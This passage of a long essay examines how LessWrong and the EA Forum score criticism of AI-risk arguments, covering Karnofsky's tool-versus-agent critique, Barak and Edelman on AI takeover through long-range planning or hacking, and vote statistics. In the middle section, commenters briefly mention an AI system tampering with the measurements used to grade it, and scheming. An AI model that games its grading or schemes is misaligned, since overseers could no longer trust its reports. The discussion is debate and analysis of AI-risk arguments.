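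"AI as Normal Technology", an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, was one of the most prominent academic criticisms to appear in 2025. They expect AI to change society over decades, much as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt even very capable inventions. They think people can keep control by familiar means such as auditing, monitoring and limits on what a system may do, and they would rather make society resilient to accidents and misuse than restrict who has the technology. This is close to LeCun's view that engineers will build in safeguards, but Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on institutions and less on the machine's objective.

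No score is available for any forum post about their essay. The February 2026 copy of the skepticism page lists no such post, and none of the posts it lists from 2025 or 2026 names an academic skeptic in its title. No title on the page mentions LeCun or Mitchell, even though Pace's transcript had over 200 points. Users choose which posts to add to the page, so it is an incomplete guide to what members discussed. Most of the listed posts are criticism that people wrote for the forum themselves.

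## Philosophy bloggers and other outsiders who posted their own criticism

LeCun and Mitchell mostly left it to members to bring their arguments to LessWrong. Other outsiders posted there themselves, so readers were voting on the critic's own text. In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, posted an attack on the forum's central organisation, the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). Donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend it. He thought its arguments were wrong and badly made, and that its mission would probably do better if donors withheld their money. He posted the piece only on LessWrong because he believed everyone who cared would see it there.

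### Karnofsky on tools and agents

The institute wanted to work out how to give a superhuman AI system "Friendly" goals, meaning goals compatible with what humans want. Karnofsky asked readers to imagine that it had apparently succeeded, and that 100 of the world's best-qualified people had checked a formal argument for the system's friendliness. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. The programmers might have formalised their values wrongly, or formalised them correctly without seeing that the values themselves were catastrophic. The system's picture of the world might also contain a flaw that appeared only after the system had changed its surroundings. He thought complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

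His other main objection was that the institute had ignored a safer kind of machine. Google Maps compares many routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the user is free to ignore it. Karnofsky called software like this a "tool" and contrasted it with an "agent". Given data D and a quantity P to maximise, both start with the same calculation:

A* = the action A that maximises P, given D

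An agent then carries out A*, while a tool only displays it, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives. Karnofsky saw no reason for a tool to deceive its user, since its instructions are only to calculate and report. He also thought a sufficiently intelligent tool could help people work out how to build a safe agent, which might make the institute's earlier work unnecessary.

He answered several objections he had already heard. He argued that if someone used a tool to improve its own design, the process could stop after a set number of rounds and produce a better tool. If the tool needed more data, it could report this and let a person decide. Programmers who released an agent to beat their rivals to power would already be ignoring ordinary caution, so they were unlikely to wait for a theory of friendliness.

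### The institute's answer

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, read a draft of Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and told him that the complaints were generally either correct or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing. In the comments on the post, Muehlhauser recalled that when he took over, he phoned the institute's advisers, and most of them told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky wrote that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation and had known it. One reader said this frankness had made them fall in love with the institute. Another wondered whether people who had skipped the basic books on running a nonprofit might also be missing something basic when they disagreed with mainstream AI researchers.

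The institute conceded less about tools. One of its leaders, apparently Yudkowsky, answered that most designs for a very powerful system are lethal, and that calling the system a tool doesn't make it much easier to find a design that isn't lethal. He allowed that tools might be somewhat safer. A commenter pointed out that driving directions are harmless, but someone who followed a long and clever plan without understanding it could take over the world by accident.

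A system administrator described how tools turn into agents in practice. They would write a program to answer a question, and once it answered reliably, they would let it act on the answer with as little human input as possible. Even after long experience, the results sometimes surprised them. The objection has held up, since companies have turned language models that answered questions into agents that do the work. Karnofsky's point about reckless programmers doesn't apply here, because the administrator acted sensibly at every step.

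According to LessWrong Wiki's *Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky's post became the most-upvoted article in the site's history at that point. The Alignment Forum's *Holden Karnofsky* repeats the claim, but no score or vote count is available. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky each wrote a formal reply, and another member opened separate discussions of Karnofsky's individual objections. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser praised the clarity and substance of the criticism and said he hoped to answer in kind.

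One commenter denied that any of this showed tolerance of dissent, arguing that members with less impressive credentials had made similar criticisms in the site's secondary section, where hardly anyone noticed. Muehlhauser had already linked to several critical contributions with good scores. A third person thought that Karnofsky had mostly summarised doubts many members already held. If so, some of the upvotes came from people who already agreed with him.

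The post is still good evidence against the simplest complaint, that LessWrong punishes outsiders for criticizing its leaders. It is much weaker evidence of how LessWrong treats skeptics of AI risk, because Karnofsky considered reducing existential risk a promising area for philanthropy. In one respect he was more pessimistic than the institute, since he expected even its best plan to end in disaster.

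### Barak and Edelman on long-range strategy

Ten years later, the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman (2022) disputed the basic case in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"*. They argued that the fear of losing control to AI rests on assumptions the evidence doesn't support. They told LessWrong readers that the essay was also for a wider audience and that many of its terms would be familiar. They denied being AI skeptics, and expected AI to surpass current human performance in software engineering, hacking and parts of science. On Barak's blog, they also placed themselves in "Reform AI Alignment", the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's name for a less apocalyptic camp than Yudkowsky's.

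Their argument has four steps.

1. Some work produces things that people can judge on their merits, such as a program or a design for a bridge. Other work, such as running a country, requires strategies that people can judge only by carrying them out for years.
2. Large social systems are chaotic. Beyond a certain horizon, even a brilliant forecaster does no better than someone with a simple rule of thumb.
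3. AI will therefore have its greatest advantage in short-term work, and people can use AI systems that have only short-term goals.
4. An AI system with long-term goals would have to compete with humans who have all that short-term AI on their side, and it probably wouldn't have an overwhelming advantage.

Barak and Edelman pictured two rival firms, one run entirely by AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers. As evidence that intelligence matters less at the top, they cited scores from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who ran companies with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Doctors averaged about 1.2, yet the chief executives earned three times as much. If quick information processing were the key to leadership, they argued, leaders would come from the top 0.1 percent of scores, about 3 standard deviations above the mean.

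A commenter objected that this doesn't follow. If success depends on anything besides intelligence, choosing the most successful people will pull down their average intelligence, even if more intelligence always helps. A simple model shows how. Let success be

S = aI + bX, with a² + b² = 1

where I is intelligence, X is everything else, and both are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. People whose success is 3 standard deviations above average will have an average intelligence of 3a. If that average is 0.85, then a is about 0.28. In this model each extra standard deviation of intelligence still adds 0.28 to success, so a machine 10 standard deviations above the human average would gain 2.8 from intelligence alone. The Swedish figures are compatible with a large advantage for such a machine. They don't establish one either, because the returns could flatten out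 beyond the human range, as Barak and Edelman believed.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, thought they had misapplied chaos theory. The usual results concern systems confined to a limited range of states, whereas wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time. One of the two replied that such trends are predictable, but that a simple forecast captures them about as well as a complicated one and the rest is noise. This defends their claim about forecasting, but a strategist may not need to forecast the economy in 2060 if it can gather resources now and respond to events as they happen.

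Another commenter doubted that systems trained on short-term tasks would keep short-term goals. If a system learned to tamper with the measurements used to grade its work, people might start judging it over longer periods, which would train it to plan further ahead. The same commenter also raised the possibility of scheming. A participant answered that this was speculative but plausible, and that most predictions about what training favours would probably turn out wrong. Belrose, Pope and their critics debated scheming at much greater length in 2024.

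Someone else guessed Yudkowsky would say that a superhuman system with no advantage in long-range planning would choose short plans that used the advantages it did have, such as hacking into as many computers as possible. This may be the most serious problem for the essay, since Barak and Edelman themselves expected AI to become better than people at hacking. Their answer was that people could use short-term AI to make their systems far more secure. The disagreement then depends on whether AI helps defenders as much as attackers, and hardly at all on long-term strategy.

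The comments under *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* were courteous and often detailed, and several people called it a great post before explaining what they thought was wrong with it. No score or vote count for the post is available. Barak and Edelman disputed the third step of the basic case, as Grace had a few weeks earlier, and readers responded similarly.

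### A blogger's attack on Yudkowsky

The philosophy blogger omnizoid, who writes Bentham's Bulldog, got a much worse reception when he posted *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* on LessWrong and the EA Forum in August 2023. He wrote that he had once read Yudkowsky "religiously" but had come to notice that Yudkowsky sounded convincing only on subjects omnizoid knew nothing about.

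This post criticized Yudkowsky rather than the case for AI risk, and its main examples came from the philosophy of mind, decision theory and animal consciousness. People sometimes mention it as an example of how LessWrong treats critics. The blogger listed some of Yudkowsky's failed predictions, including one that nanotechnology would probably kill everyone by 2010, and quoted a critic of his views on AI, but said that AI was outside his own expertise. He called AI "a genuine risk" and thought Yudkowsky had probably done more good than harm by warning about it.

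The best of them concerned philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that are physically identical to humans but have no conscious experience. Some philosophers argue that if such beings are possible, consciousness must be something beyond the physical facts. Yudkowsky had treated this as an argument that consciousness has no effects, and attacked that conclusion. The philosopher David Chalmers, who defends the argument, had told him years earlier that the argument doesn't require this conclusion and that he didn't hold it himself. Several LessWrong readers who disliked the post accepted that Yudkowsky had misread his opponents on this point.

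Readers were less impressed by the section on decision theory. Under Yudkowsky's theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of every copy of its decision procedure, including the copy in the mind of someone predicting its behaviour. The blogger thought this led to absurd choices in some cases of blackmail. Readers replied that the cases looked absurd only because they involved a blackmailer with almost perfect foresight. One added that experts still disagree about the question, so Yudkowsky's position on it could hardly show that he was egregiously wrong.

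Much of the irritation was about tone. The blogger had opened by quoting the linguist Paul Postal on Noam Chomsky, "He will lie just for the fun of it". A reader complained that this implied an accusation of lying that the rest of the post never made. On 27 August the blogger wrote that the tone had not been ideal and that he was changing much of it. In the edited copy, he omits the sentence about lying and says he doesn't consider Yudkowsky knowingly dishonest.

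### The scores on two forums

A commenter on the EA Forum noted that the post had 57 karma, 106 votes and 116 comments there, and called this "mixed" at best. On LessWrong, one reader reported a score of −9 from 63 votes, and another reported −24 from 75 votes. No dates are available for these comments.

The EA Forum figures can't come from votes of equal weight. Suppose u people voted up and d voted down, each with the same whole-number weight w. Then

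w(u − d) = 57 and u + d = 106

If two whole numbers add up to an even number, their difference is also even. So u − d is even, and multiplying it by w can't give 57, which is odd. Some votes must have counted for more than others.

The score also implies many downvotes. If everyone had voted up, it would have been at least 106. If upvotes and downvotes had the same average weight w, the number of downvotes was

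d = ½(106 − 57/w)

which gives about 25 for an average weight of 1 and about 39 for an average weight of 2. So at least a quarter of the voters probably disliked the post. A few very heavy downvotes could have produced the same score, but that would require an unusual group of voters.

The reader who recorded a score of −24 on LessWrong estimated that 40 to 44 percent of voters there had upvoted. Under the same assumption about up and down votes, this implies an average vote weight of roughly 1.6 to 2.7. Applying those weights to the EA Forum gives a rough comparison.

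| | LessWrong | EA Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded score | −24 | 57 |
| Votes | 75 | 106 |
| Estimated share voting up | 40–44% | 60–67% |

LessWrong received the post worse than the other forum did, but both were divided, and perhaps one voter in five accounts for the difference. The scores make the gap look larger, as if one forum rejected the blogger and the other embraced him. One LessWrong reader who upvoted the post was sad to see it at −9 but said this was more support than they would have predicted.

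### How to criticize an author

Yudkowsky objected that the blogger had put his negative judgements before his substantive arguments. He said it was a "basic rule of epistemic conduct" that a critic should present the substantive arguments before criticizing an author's character or authority.

A member then wrote a post disputing the rule. The member argued that writers normally state a thesis before defending it, and saw no reason to treat a thesis about somebody's unreliability differently. Yudkowsky himself had opened a 2007 essay, "Beware of Stephen J. Gould", with an attack on the biologist's standing. A commenter thought the cases differed because Gould was dead and Yudkowsky was reporting what other biologists thought of him, whereas the blogger was attacking a living writer in front of people who already had strong opinions about that writer.

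The best defence of the rule was that more people read the beginning of an essay than the end, so if the insults come first, many readers will see them and never reach the evidence. A commenter countered that readers have limited attention, and that a clear thesis at the start makes a piece easier to understand and refute. Both are sensible points about writing, but neither makes the order of paragraphs a basic rule of reasoning. Almost everyone in the discussion agreed that the blogger had supplied too little substance for so much scorn, which was a better complaint than Yudkowsky's.

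One participant defended Yudkowsky partly because damage to his reputation would discourage important people from reading his essays. The member who had disputed the rule replied that the essays themselves teach people not to mislead others about good reasoning to protect someone's reputation. The blogger joined the discussion and denied calling Yudkowsky a liar and a fraud.

The score also raised the question of LessWrong's automatic posting limits. The reader who recorded the −24 suggested treating the post as a test case, and thought an author supported by about two-fifths of voters should be free to reply and keep posting. In a later argument about the limits, a commenter said nobody could tell whether the community had downvoted the blogger for poor work or for contradicting its views. The site's moderators thought people can usually tell which arguments are unproductive but get drawn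 into them anyway, which makes the site worse. It isn't clear whether the limits ever stopped the blogger from answering anyone.

### The blogger on AI risk

LessWrong's response to the blogger's own views on AI risk would be a better test, but there is little evidence of it. His criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book drew the reply *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. No LessWrong score or vote count is available for anything he wrote on AI risk in 2025 or 2026, and the hostile title of one reply is weak evidence of what most readers thought.

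He also wasn't skeptical of existential risk in general, and in December 2025 he defended efforts to reduce it against criticism from the philosopher David Thorstad. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (2025), by Bentham's Bulldog, has 7 points on the EA Forum in an undated copy, far fewer than his attack on Yudkowsky had earned there. Agreeing with a forum's usual conclusion evidently doesn't guarantee a high score.

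### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad, who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and writes the blog Reflective Altruism, is closer to a real skeptic of AI risk. He reviewed Carlsmith's earlier report on the danger from AI and put the probability much lower than Carlsmith did. In his paper "Against the singularity hypothesis", he argues that nobody has adequately supported the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion. Among his reasons are that good ideas tend to become harder to find and that one slow part of a process can hold up the rest. This objection applies only to the fast route in the third step of the basic case.

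He has also questioned how much it would be worth to reduce the risk of extinction, whatever its source. Suppose every century that humanity survives has value v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

V = v(1 − r)/r

If people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f and leave later risks unchanged, they gain exactly f × v, where v is the value of one century. At a risk of 20 percent per century, the future is worth 4v, and halving this century's risk raises that to 4.5v. At 1 percent per century, halving this century's risk raises the value from 99v to 99.5v. The gain is 0.5v in both cases, so claiming that every century is more dangerous does not by itself make reducing this century's risk look more valuable.

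The usual response is that the present is unusually dangerous and later centuries will be much safer. Thorstad doubts this. Bentham's Bulldog replied that a modest chance of a much safer future is enough. If there is a 10 percent chance that humanity can reach near-permanent safety, and a 10 percent chance that nothing else destroys it first, the value of preventing a catastrophe falls by a factor of 100. He thought the future could contain so many people that this reduction hardly matters. A commenter answered that the argument now relied on advanced AI to remove nearly all other dangers, so it would not appeal to anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming.

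No LessWrong discussion of Thorstad's objections is available. That doesn't show that members ignored him, and it would be wrong to count him as an outsider they rejected.

Users of the EA Forum, where Thorstad announced his blog, did discuss his work. David Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked whether any leading organisation or thinker had properly answered Thorstad on the value of reducing extinction risk. Mathers saw little point in inviting serious criticism if people then mostly ignored it. In an August 2026 copy, the question had 117 points and the leading reply, from a user named trammell, had 148. Trammell claimed that other philosophers had refuted every important argument in Thorstad's papers on the subject before he wrote them, and that readers who knew the field therefore saw nothing new and moved on.

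Trammell's main example was a paper by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who argue that money spent on watching for asteroids does more good in the long run than the best charities do in the short run. Another user objected that most people who prioritize the distant future work on AI, where the evidence is much less precise, so a defence based on asteroids doesn't cover their work. Trammell answered that he wasn't defending work on AI risk, only saying that one of Thorstad's papers had failed. The highest-scoring answer to Mathers therefore didn't address Thorstad's doubts about AI.

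## Whether optimists are downvoted

The complaint that LessWrong downvotes optimists usually comes from users describing their own experience. BrickedKeyboard, who claims to work on the architecture of AI systems in commercial use, wrote on a rival forum that LessWrong users downvoted them whenever they described a control method that works today and suggested it could work on more powerful systems. Accounts like this are hard to check, because a reader can't tell whether voters disliked the optimism, the engineering or the tone. They also tend to run together four claims:

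1. Skeptical posts get lower scores than other posts about AI.
2. Skeptical posts get lower scores than equally good posts on the other side.
3. Skeptics from outside get lower scores than skeptics with standing on the site.
4. Voters score skeptics fairly, but the people they criticize don't answer them.

Testing whether skeptical posts score lower requires the scores of all AI posts over some period, sorted by stance on AI risk. Comparing them with equally good posts also requires a measure of quality that doesn't come from the votes. Outsiders' posts may do badly whatever they argue, so the test should compare outside skeptics with other outsiders as well as with inside skeptics. Votes are weak evidence of whether anyone answered a post, and checking that requires reading the replies.

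If only the best skeptics bother to post, skeptical posts could have a high average score even though voters mark each one down a little for its skepticism.

If "downvoted" means a score below zero, the complaint is mostly wrong about the skeptical posts that members have collected. In a 2 February 2026 copy of LessWrong's page on AI risk skepticism, only 1 of the 34 posts had a negative score. That post doesn't sound skeptical, since it asks how the heads of AI companies respond to "our concerns". The median score was 27. Five posts had exactly 1 point, the starting score for a newcomer's post, so probably hardly anyone voted on them, and their writers could fairly complain of being ignored. But the page lists only posts, and BrickedKeyboard seems to have been talking about comments.

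### The early thread about karma

The claim about equally good posts goes back at least to *Meta*, the thread from the site's early years about karma and unpopular positions. The member who started it thought LessWrong treated the best dissent well. The unfairness was in the middle:

| Quality | Agrees with the site's usual view | Disagrees with it |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | High score | High score |
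| Moderately high | Good positive score | 0 to 2 |
| Moderately low | 0 to −1 | Solidly negative |
| Very low | Negative score | (no figure given) |

This claim is more careful than most later versions of the complaint and harder to refute. Grace's success doesn't count against it, because excellent dissent should do well if the claim is true. An incompetent post that does badly doesn't support it either. The only useful evidence is how middling posts are received, and people rarely remember or cite those.

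Several participants shared the impression. One thought the problem was limited to a few "third rails", and that other dissenting comments nearly always ended at zero or above even if they weren't very good. Another often saw dissenting comments reach 6 or 7 points. After rereading the claim, though, this participant decided the two impressions were mostly compatible, because the line between high and moderately high quality is so subjective. A third disagreed outright, thinking that moderately good disagreement earned at least as much karma as moderately good agreement.

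One member criticized cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), the idea of explosive self-improvement in AI, and the site's enthusiasm for Bayesian reasoning, and readers upvoted almost all of these comments. The member admitted that people may be biased about the quality of their own writing. They said they put their arguments in terms the site's users liked, such as expected utility, and volunteered weaknesses in their own position. Someone else found that showing their work, with links, could earn karma even for a comment that turned out to be wrong.

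This advice is useful, but it partly supports the original complaint. If a dissenter has to supply links, use local vocabulary and list weaknesses to get the score a supporter gets without doing so, voters are holding the dissenter to a higher standard. Nobody in the thread checked how often supporters did these things.

The participants argued over one case, that of a follower of the philosopher Karl Popper who had been attacking Bayesianism on the site. Four posts on the subject had drawn nearly 600 comments, yet the critic's three posts had scores of 0 or −1 and the other had a score of 4. One participant called the critic a high-quality commenter and asked the others to explain the low karma. They answered that the critic demanded more scholarship from others than from himself and didn't follow through when people asked for more information. The two sides agreed on the scores but disagreed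 about the quality of the critic's work, so the scores couldn't settle the dispute.

A participant with the power to ban spam said they replied to comments with one or two separate problems but downvoted those with three or more tangled together, because any reply they started seemed inadequate. A comment from a critic with unfamiliar assumptions could easily fall into the second group, and would then get a low score and no explanation.

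In a discussion years later, one user wrote that the karma system "seems to bully people into conforming", and others asked for examples. Another user called the request a trap, arguing that examples of truly unpopular opinions get strong downvotes, while safe ones get upvotes along with disagreement votes, which lets the community feel tolerant. A different participant said their own thoughts on alignment consistently got upvotes and lots of disagreement.

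### Newcomers who read the scores

In another early discussion of the reputation system, a member argued that visible downvotes could discourage skeptics even if voters were perfectly tolerant. A skeptical newcomer reads a few dozen posts and notices that those that agree with the community's views tend to have high scores and those that disagree tend to have low ones. The high-scoring posts may come mostly from bright, well-spoken regulars and the low-scoring ones from trolls and crackpots, but the newcomer can't easily know this and reasonably concludes that skepticism is unwelcome.

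The member added that trolls have little reason to care about low scores. If these deter sincere, well-informed dissenters more than insincere ones, the dissent that remains gets worse, and the next newcomer sees an even stronger pattern. The member suggested encouraging people to play devil's advocate, but expected this to be hard to coordinate.

Some testimony supports the first part of this. The person whose complaint started that discussion had heard from people who read the site without posting, and who gave the reputation system as one reason. Others replied that they had criticized the site's leading ideas and received upvotes. Both accounts can be true, because people who do well are more likely to stay and post about it than people who are put off.

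### The bet against short timelines

People who think LessWrong rewards criticism usually cite an example. In 2022, for instance, an anonymous user wrote that members did much better by promoting concern about AI risk than by dismissing it. Someone replied with a link to "a post arguing against AI x-risk concerns" that had over three times the karma of any other post from the same day.

Barnett and Besiroglu posted *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* the day after another user put the chance that AI would reach extremely dangerous capabilities within three to seven years at over 30 percent. They thought this was far too high. They listed seven milestones, including a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away. They offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these would happen by the start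 of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at three to one in their own favour.

The claim about the bet's score was roughly right. In an undated copy of LessWrong's archive, the bet has 199 points, 2.8 times the 71 points of the next highest of the 15 posts listed for that day.

But doubting short timelines is not doubting the risk. Someone can expect dangerous AI in 2070 and still think it will kill everyone. Barnett wrote in the comments about the type of AI "we should be worried about", and his disagreement was over how far off it was. It isn't even clear that the bet contradicted the post it answered. A person who took the 2030 bet would win $1,000 with probability p and lose $3,000 otherwise, so it was worth taking only if

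1,000p − 3,000(1 − p) > 0, that is, p > 0.75

A commenter pointed out that the other post had put the chance of general AI at only about 30 percent. The pair replied that their milestones fell well short of general AI, so anyone who gave general AI a 30 percent chance should consider the milestones much more likely. They added that they were also offering even odds on 2026.

The same day's archive contains a better example of what the anonymous user had in mind. Jonathan Paulson's "Why Instrumental Goals are not a big AI Safety Problem" disputes one of the reasons for expecting AI systems to seize control, and it has 0 points and seven comments. Paulson's post may have been weaker than the bet, and two posts can't show how people vote in general. But anyone who counts the bet as evidence of tolerance should also take this post into account.

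One commenter also complained that moderators had put the bet on the front page, which gave it a karma boost that the earlier post hadn't had. Karma can reflect a post's placement as well as readers' opinions of it. Limiting the comparison to a single day can also mislead. In a ranking of LessWrong posts from April 2022, at least seven scored higher than the bet, one of them with 280 points.

The votes on the later concessions are slightly better evidence for tolerance. Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December. Barnett's two posts about changing his mind had 143 and 132 points, according to links beneath the original post, so both got less karma than the offer of the bet. If voters had only been rewarding alarm, one would expect them to give more karma to the admissions that the bet had been a mistake, although a novel bet is also more fun to read than a concession.

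Another defender pointed out that Christiano's list of disagreements with Yudkowsky was for a while the site's highest-scoring post. Christiano, too, thought the danger from AI was real.

### The cases side by side

The table gives LessWrong scores for the main texts by critics and for a member's defence of LeCun. "Not found" in the last column means no reply is known, though one may exist. The scores dated 2 February 2026 come from the skepticism page.

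| Text | Year | Author's standing | Who posted it | Score | Vote count | Date read | Reply from the person criticized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky on the Singularity Institute | 2012 | Outsider | Author | Not found | Not found | – | Yes, formal replies |
| LeCun's debate with Russell | 2019 | Outsiders | Pace | 221 | Not found | 24 Apr 2026 | Yes, in the debate |
| *Fetch The Coffee!* | 2019 | Insider | Author | 7 | Not found | 26 Aug 2026 | Not found |
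| Richards interview | 2022 | Outsider | Trazzi | 41 | Not found | 2 Feb 2026 | No single target |
| Christiano on Yudkowsky | 2022 | Insider | Author | 898 | Not found | 6 Apr 2025 | Not found |
| Pope on the evolution analogy | 2022 | Insider | Author | 82 | Not found | 2 Feb 2026 | Not found |
| Grace on the basic case | 2022 | Insider | Author | 375 | Not found | 2 Feb 2026 | Brief, from Soares |
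| Barak and Edelman on long-range strategy | 2022 | Outsiders | Authors | Not found | Not found | – | No single target |
| Pope's objections to Yudkowsky | 2023 | Insider | Author | 363 | Not found | 2 Feb 2026 | Brief |
| Bentham's Bulldog on Yudkowsky | 2023 | Outsider | Author | −24 | 75 | Undated | Yes, about its structure |
| Pope and Belrose, "AI is easy to control" | 2023 | Insiders | Not found | Not found | Not found | – | No single target |
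| Belrose and Pope on counting arguments | 2024 | Insiders | Authors | 111 | Not found | 2 Feb 2026 | Long, from Carlsmith |
| Turner on arguments for AI risk | 2024 | Insider | Author | 173 | Not found | 2 Feb 2026 | No single target |

The table has no LessWrong score for a post in which an outsider argued against the basic case, so it can't confirm that insiders do better, as they appear to. The scores for Karnofsky and for Barak and Edelman are missing, and Bentham's Bulldog attacked Yudkowsky's reliability, not the basic case. The scores for the LeCun debate and the Richards interview went to the members who posted them.

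The skepticism page has one post that might fill the gap. In 2023 two academic philosophers, Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, argued that "language agents", AI systems that use a language model to make plans in ordinary words, reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. Their post had 39 points and 14 comments on 2 February 2026. Its score was above the page's median but far below Grace's, and a single post is weak evidence of how outsiders are received in general.

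Nina Panickssery, an insider who had been posting skeptical arguments on LessWrong since at least 2023, criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book in a review there that September. The page shows 43 points and one comment for her review.

Scores vary widely even between posts with the same author and stance. The writer titotal posted two skeptical essays thirteen days apart in May 2023. In the February 2026 copy, one had 5 points and the other had 90. With differences that large, any penalty for skepticism would be detectable only if the penalty were large or the sample were big.

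Readers argue with the skeptics at length. The counting essay had 200 comments and 111 points, and another optimistic post, whose author no longer endorsed that version, had 129 comments and only 28 points. Grace's post had three times as many points as comments. It is wrong to say that skeptics get no replies. The complaint that the people they criticize don't reply is stronger, but even that record varies. Karnofsky received formal replies, while Pope received a few lines from Yudkowsky. To show that skeptics are treated worse than other critics, someone would have to count how often the same people answer those other critics.

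A lack of replies doesn't prove that a critic was right either, because readers may downvote a post without replying when they think it isn't worth an answer. One LessWrong user, whose post had received 20 downvotes and a single comment, concluded that people disagreed but couldn't prove them wrong.

### A fair test

A fair test would start with every post about AI risk from some period, rather than with the ones people remember. It would then convert each score into a rank among posts from the same forum and month:

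percentile = 100 × (AI posts that month with a lower score) / (other AI posts that month)

Ranks are better than raw scores here because a few posts like "AGI Ruin" score so high that they would dominate an average. Comparing posts within a month also removes most of the effect of growth in the site's readership and changes in its vote weights, though it doesn't remove every distortion. In the first week of April 2022, LessWrong replaced karma with "Good Heart Tokens" worth a dollar each, and the week ended just before the bet appeared. A user joked about this when someone brought up the bet's score.

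The researcher should also read all the scores on the same day, since they keep changing. An older copy of LessWrong's skepticism page has Turner's essay at 160 points and the counting essay at 99, so both later gained 12 or 13. Jacob Cannell's "Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom" fell from 109 to 91. The older copy is dated 13 December 2025, but it shows the page as it stood before an edit of 17 January 2025, so its scores probably predate that edit too.

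Posts also need to be ranked separately on each forum. On the Alignment Forum's version of LessWrong's skepticism page, in a copy from about late 2024, Grace's post had 91 points, Pope's objections 79, Turner's essay 49 and the counting essay 24. Each score is between 22 and 31 percent of the post's score in the older LessWrong copy. This would suggest that the specialists were harder on skeptics only if the percentages for other posts were higher, and nobody has published those.

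Next, people who can't see a post's author, score or comments should rate its stance on timelines and its stance on risk separately. Otherwise, posts like the bet will count as skeptical. The raters should include skeptics. In the recent argument about bullying, one participant suggested that people with unpopular views choose and label the examples themselves, since they say the voting is unfair. Blinding won't always work, because most regular readers would recognise Christiano's post from its first paragraph.

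The researcher can then compare the skeptic penalty for insiders with the penalty for outsiders. Suppose the average percentiles are as follows (all the numbers are invented).

| | Other AI posts | Skeptical posts | Skeptic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 70 | 62 | 8 |
| Outsiders | 50 | 30 | 20 |

Among skeptics, outsiders are 32 points behind insiders, but outsiders are also 20 points behind on other posts. Only the remaining 12 points are specific to outside skeptics, so hostility to outside criticism would not explain the whole gap.

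The overall gap can mislead as well. Suppose insiders wrote 320 of the 400 other posts but only 40 of the 100 skeptical ones. The averages are then

other posts: (320 × 70 + 80 × 50) / 400 = 66

skeptical posts: (40 × 62 + 60 × 30) / 100 = 42.8

Skeptical posts score about 23 points lower overall, a larger gap than among insiders or outsiders alone. This is partly because outsiders wrote more of the skeptical posts, and outsiders' posts score lower whether skeptical or not.

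Even 500 posts might not be enough. If percentiles in each group have a standard deviation of about 29, as they do when spread evenly from 0 to 100, the standard error of the 12-point difference is

29 × √(1/320 + 1/40 + 1/80 + 1/60) ≈ 6.9

The difference is about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could plausibly have produced it. With four times as many posts, the same difference would be nearly 3.5 standard errors, which would be convincing. Real data would be weaker evidence than that because the same people write many of the posts. For example, Pope wrote or co-wrote at least 4 of the 34 posts on the skepticism page.

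To test the claim in *Meta*, the researcher would also have to calculate the penalty separately for good, middling and poor posts. A penalty that applied only to middling posts could nearly vanish in the overall average.

A small penalty could still matter, because LessWrong uses score thresholds. One of its podcasts narrates every post with at least 125 karma, including *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*. The counting essay scored 111, which was 14 short. If its skepticism lowered its score by that much, the essay also missed out on the podcast's listeners.

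### Studies of forum votes

As of 2026, nobody appears to have published an analysis of LessWrong votes by stance on AI risk. Starting one wouldn't be hard, because LessWrong lets programs download its posts and scores. In an argument about downvotes on the EA Forum, one user suggested using that data to see whether LessWrong was better at separating karma from agreement, but no result is available.

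The closest study to this question compares topics. In *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma*, Kniejski (2025) took 189 posts that appeared on both LessWrong and the EA Forum between 6 March and 29 September 2025. He sorted them into six topics and estimated how much LessWrong karma went with each point of EA Forum karma, using a post's EA Forum score as a stand-in for its quality.

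| Topic | Posts | LessWrong karma per point of EA Forum karma |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 1.61 |
| AI safety: risks and hypothetical scenarios | 71 | 1.50 |
| AI safety: advice, hiring and other practical posts | 31 | 0.97 |
| AI safety: news and facts | 32 | 0.80 |
| Choosing between causes | 24 | 0.42 |
| Other causes, such as animal welfare | 11 | 0.34 |

LessWrong voters evidently care more about AI risk than about animal welfare, which did not surprise Kniejski. He warned that a few outliers strongly influenced the results. His model is also constrained to predict no karma on one forum for a post with none on the other, so the 59 percent of the variation it seems to explain means less than usual. The main problem for the question of stance is that skeptical and alarmed posts about AI risk would mostly fall into the same category of 71.

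One could adapt the method by adding stance to the model. For now, one can only compare a few skeptical texts with his figure of 1.50. Grace's post had 287 points in an undated copy of the EA Forum's counterpart to LessWrong's skepticism page.

| Text | EA Forum score | LessWrong score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace on the basic case | 287 | 375 | 1.31 |
| Belrose and Pope on counting arguments | 84 | 111 | 1.32 |
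| Richards interview | 63 | 41 | 0.65 |

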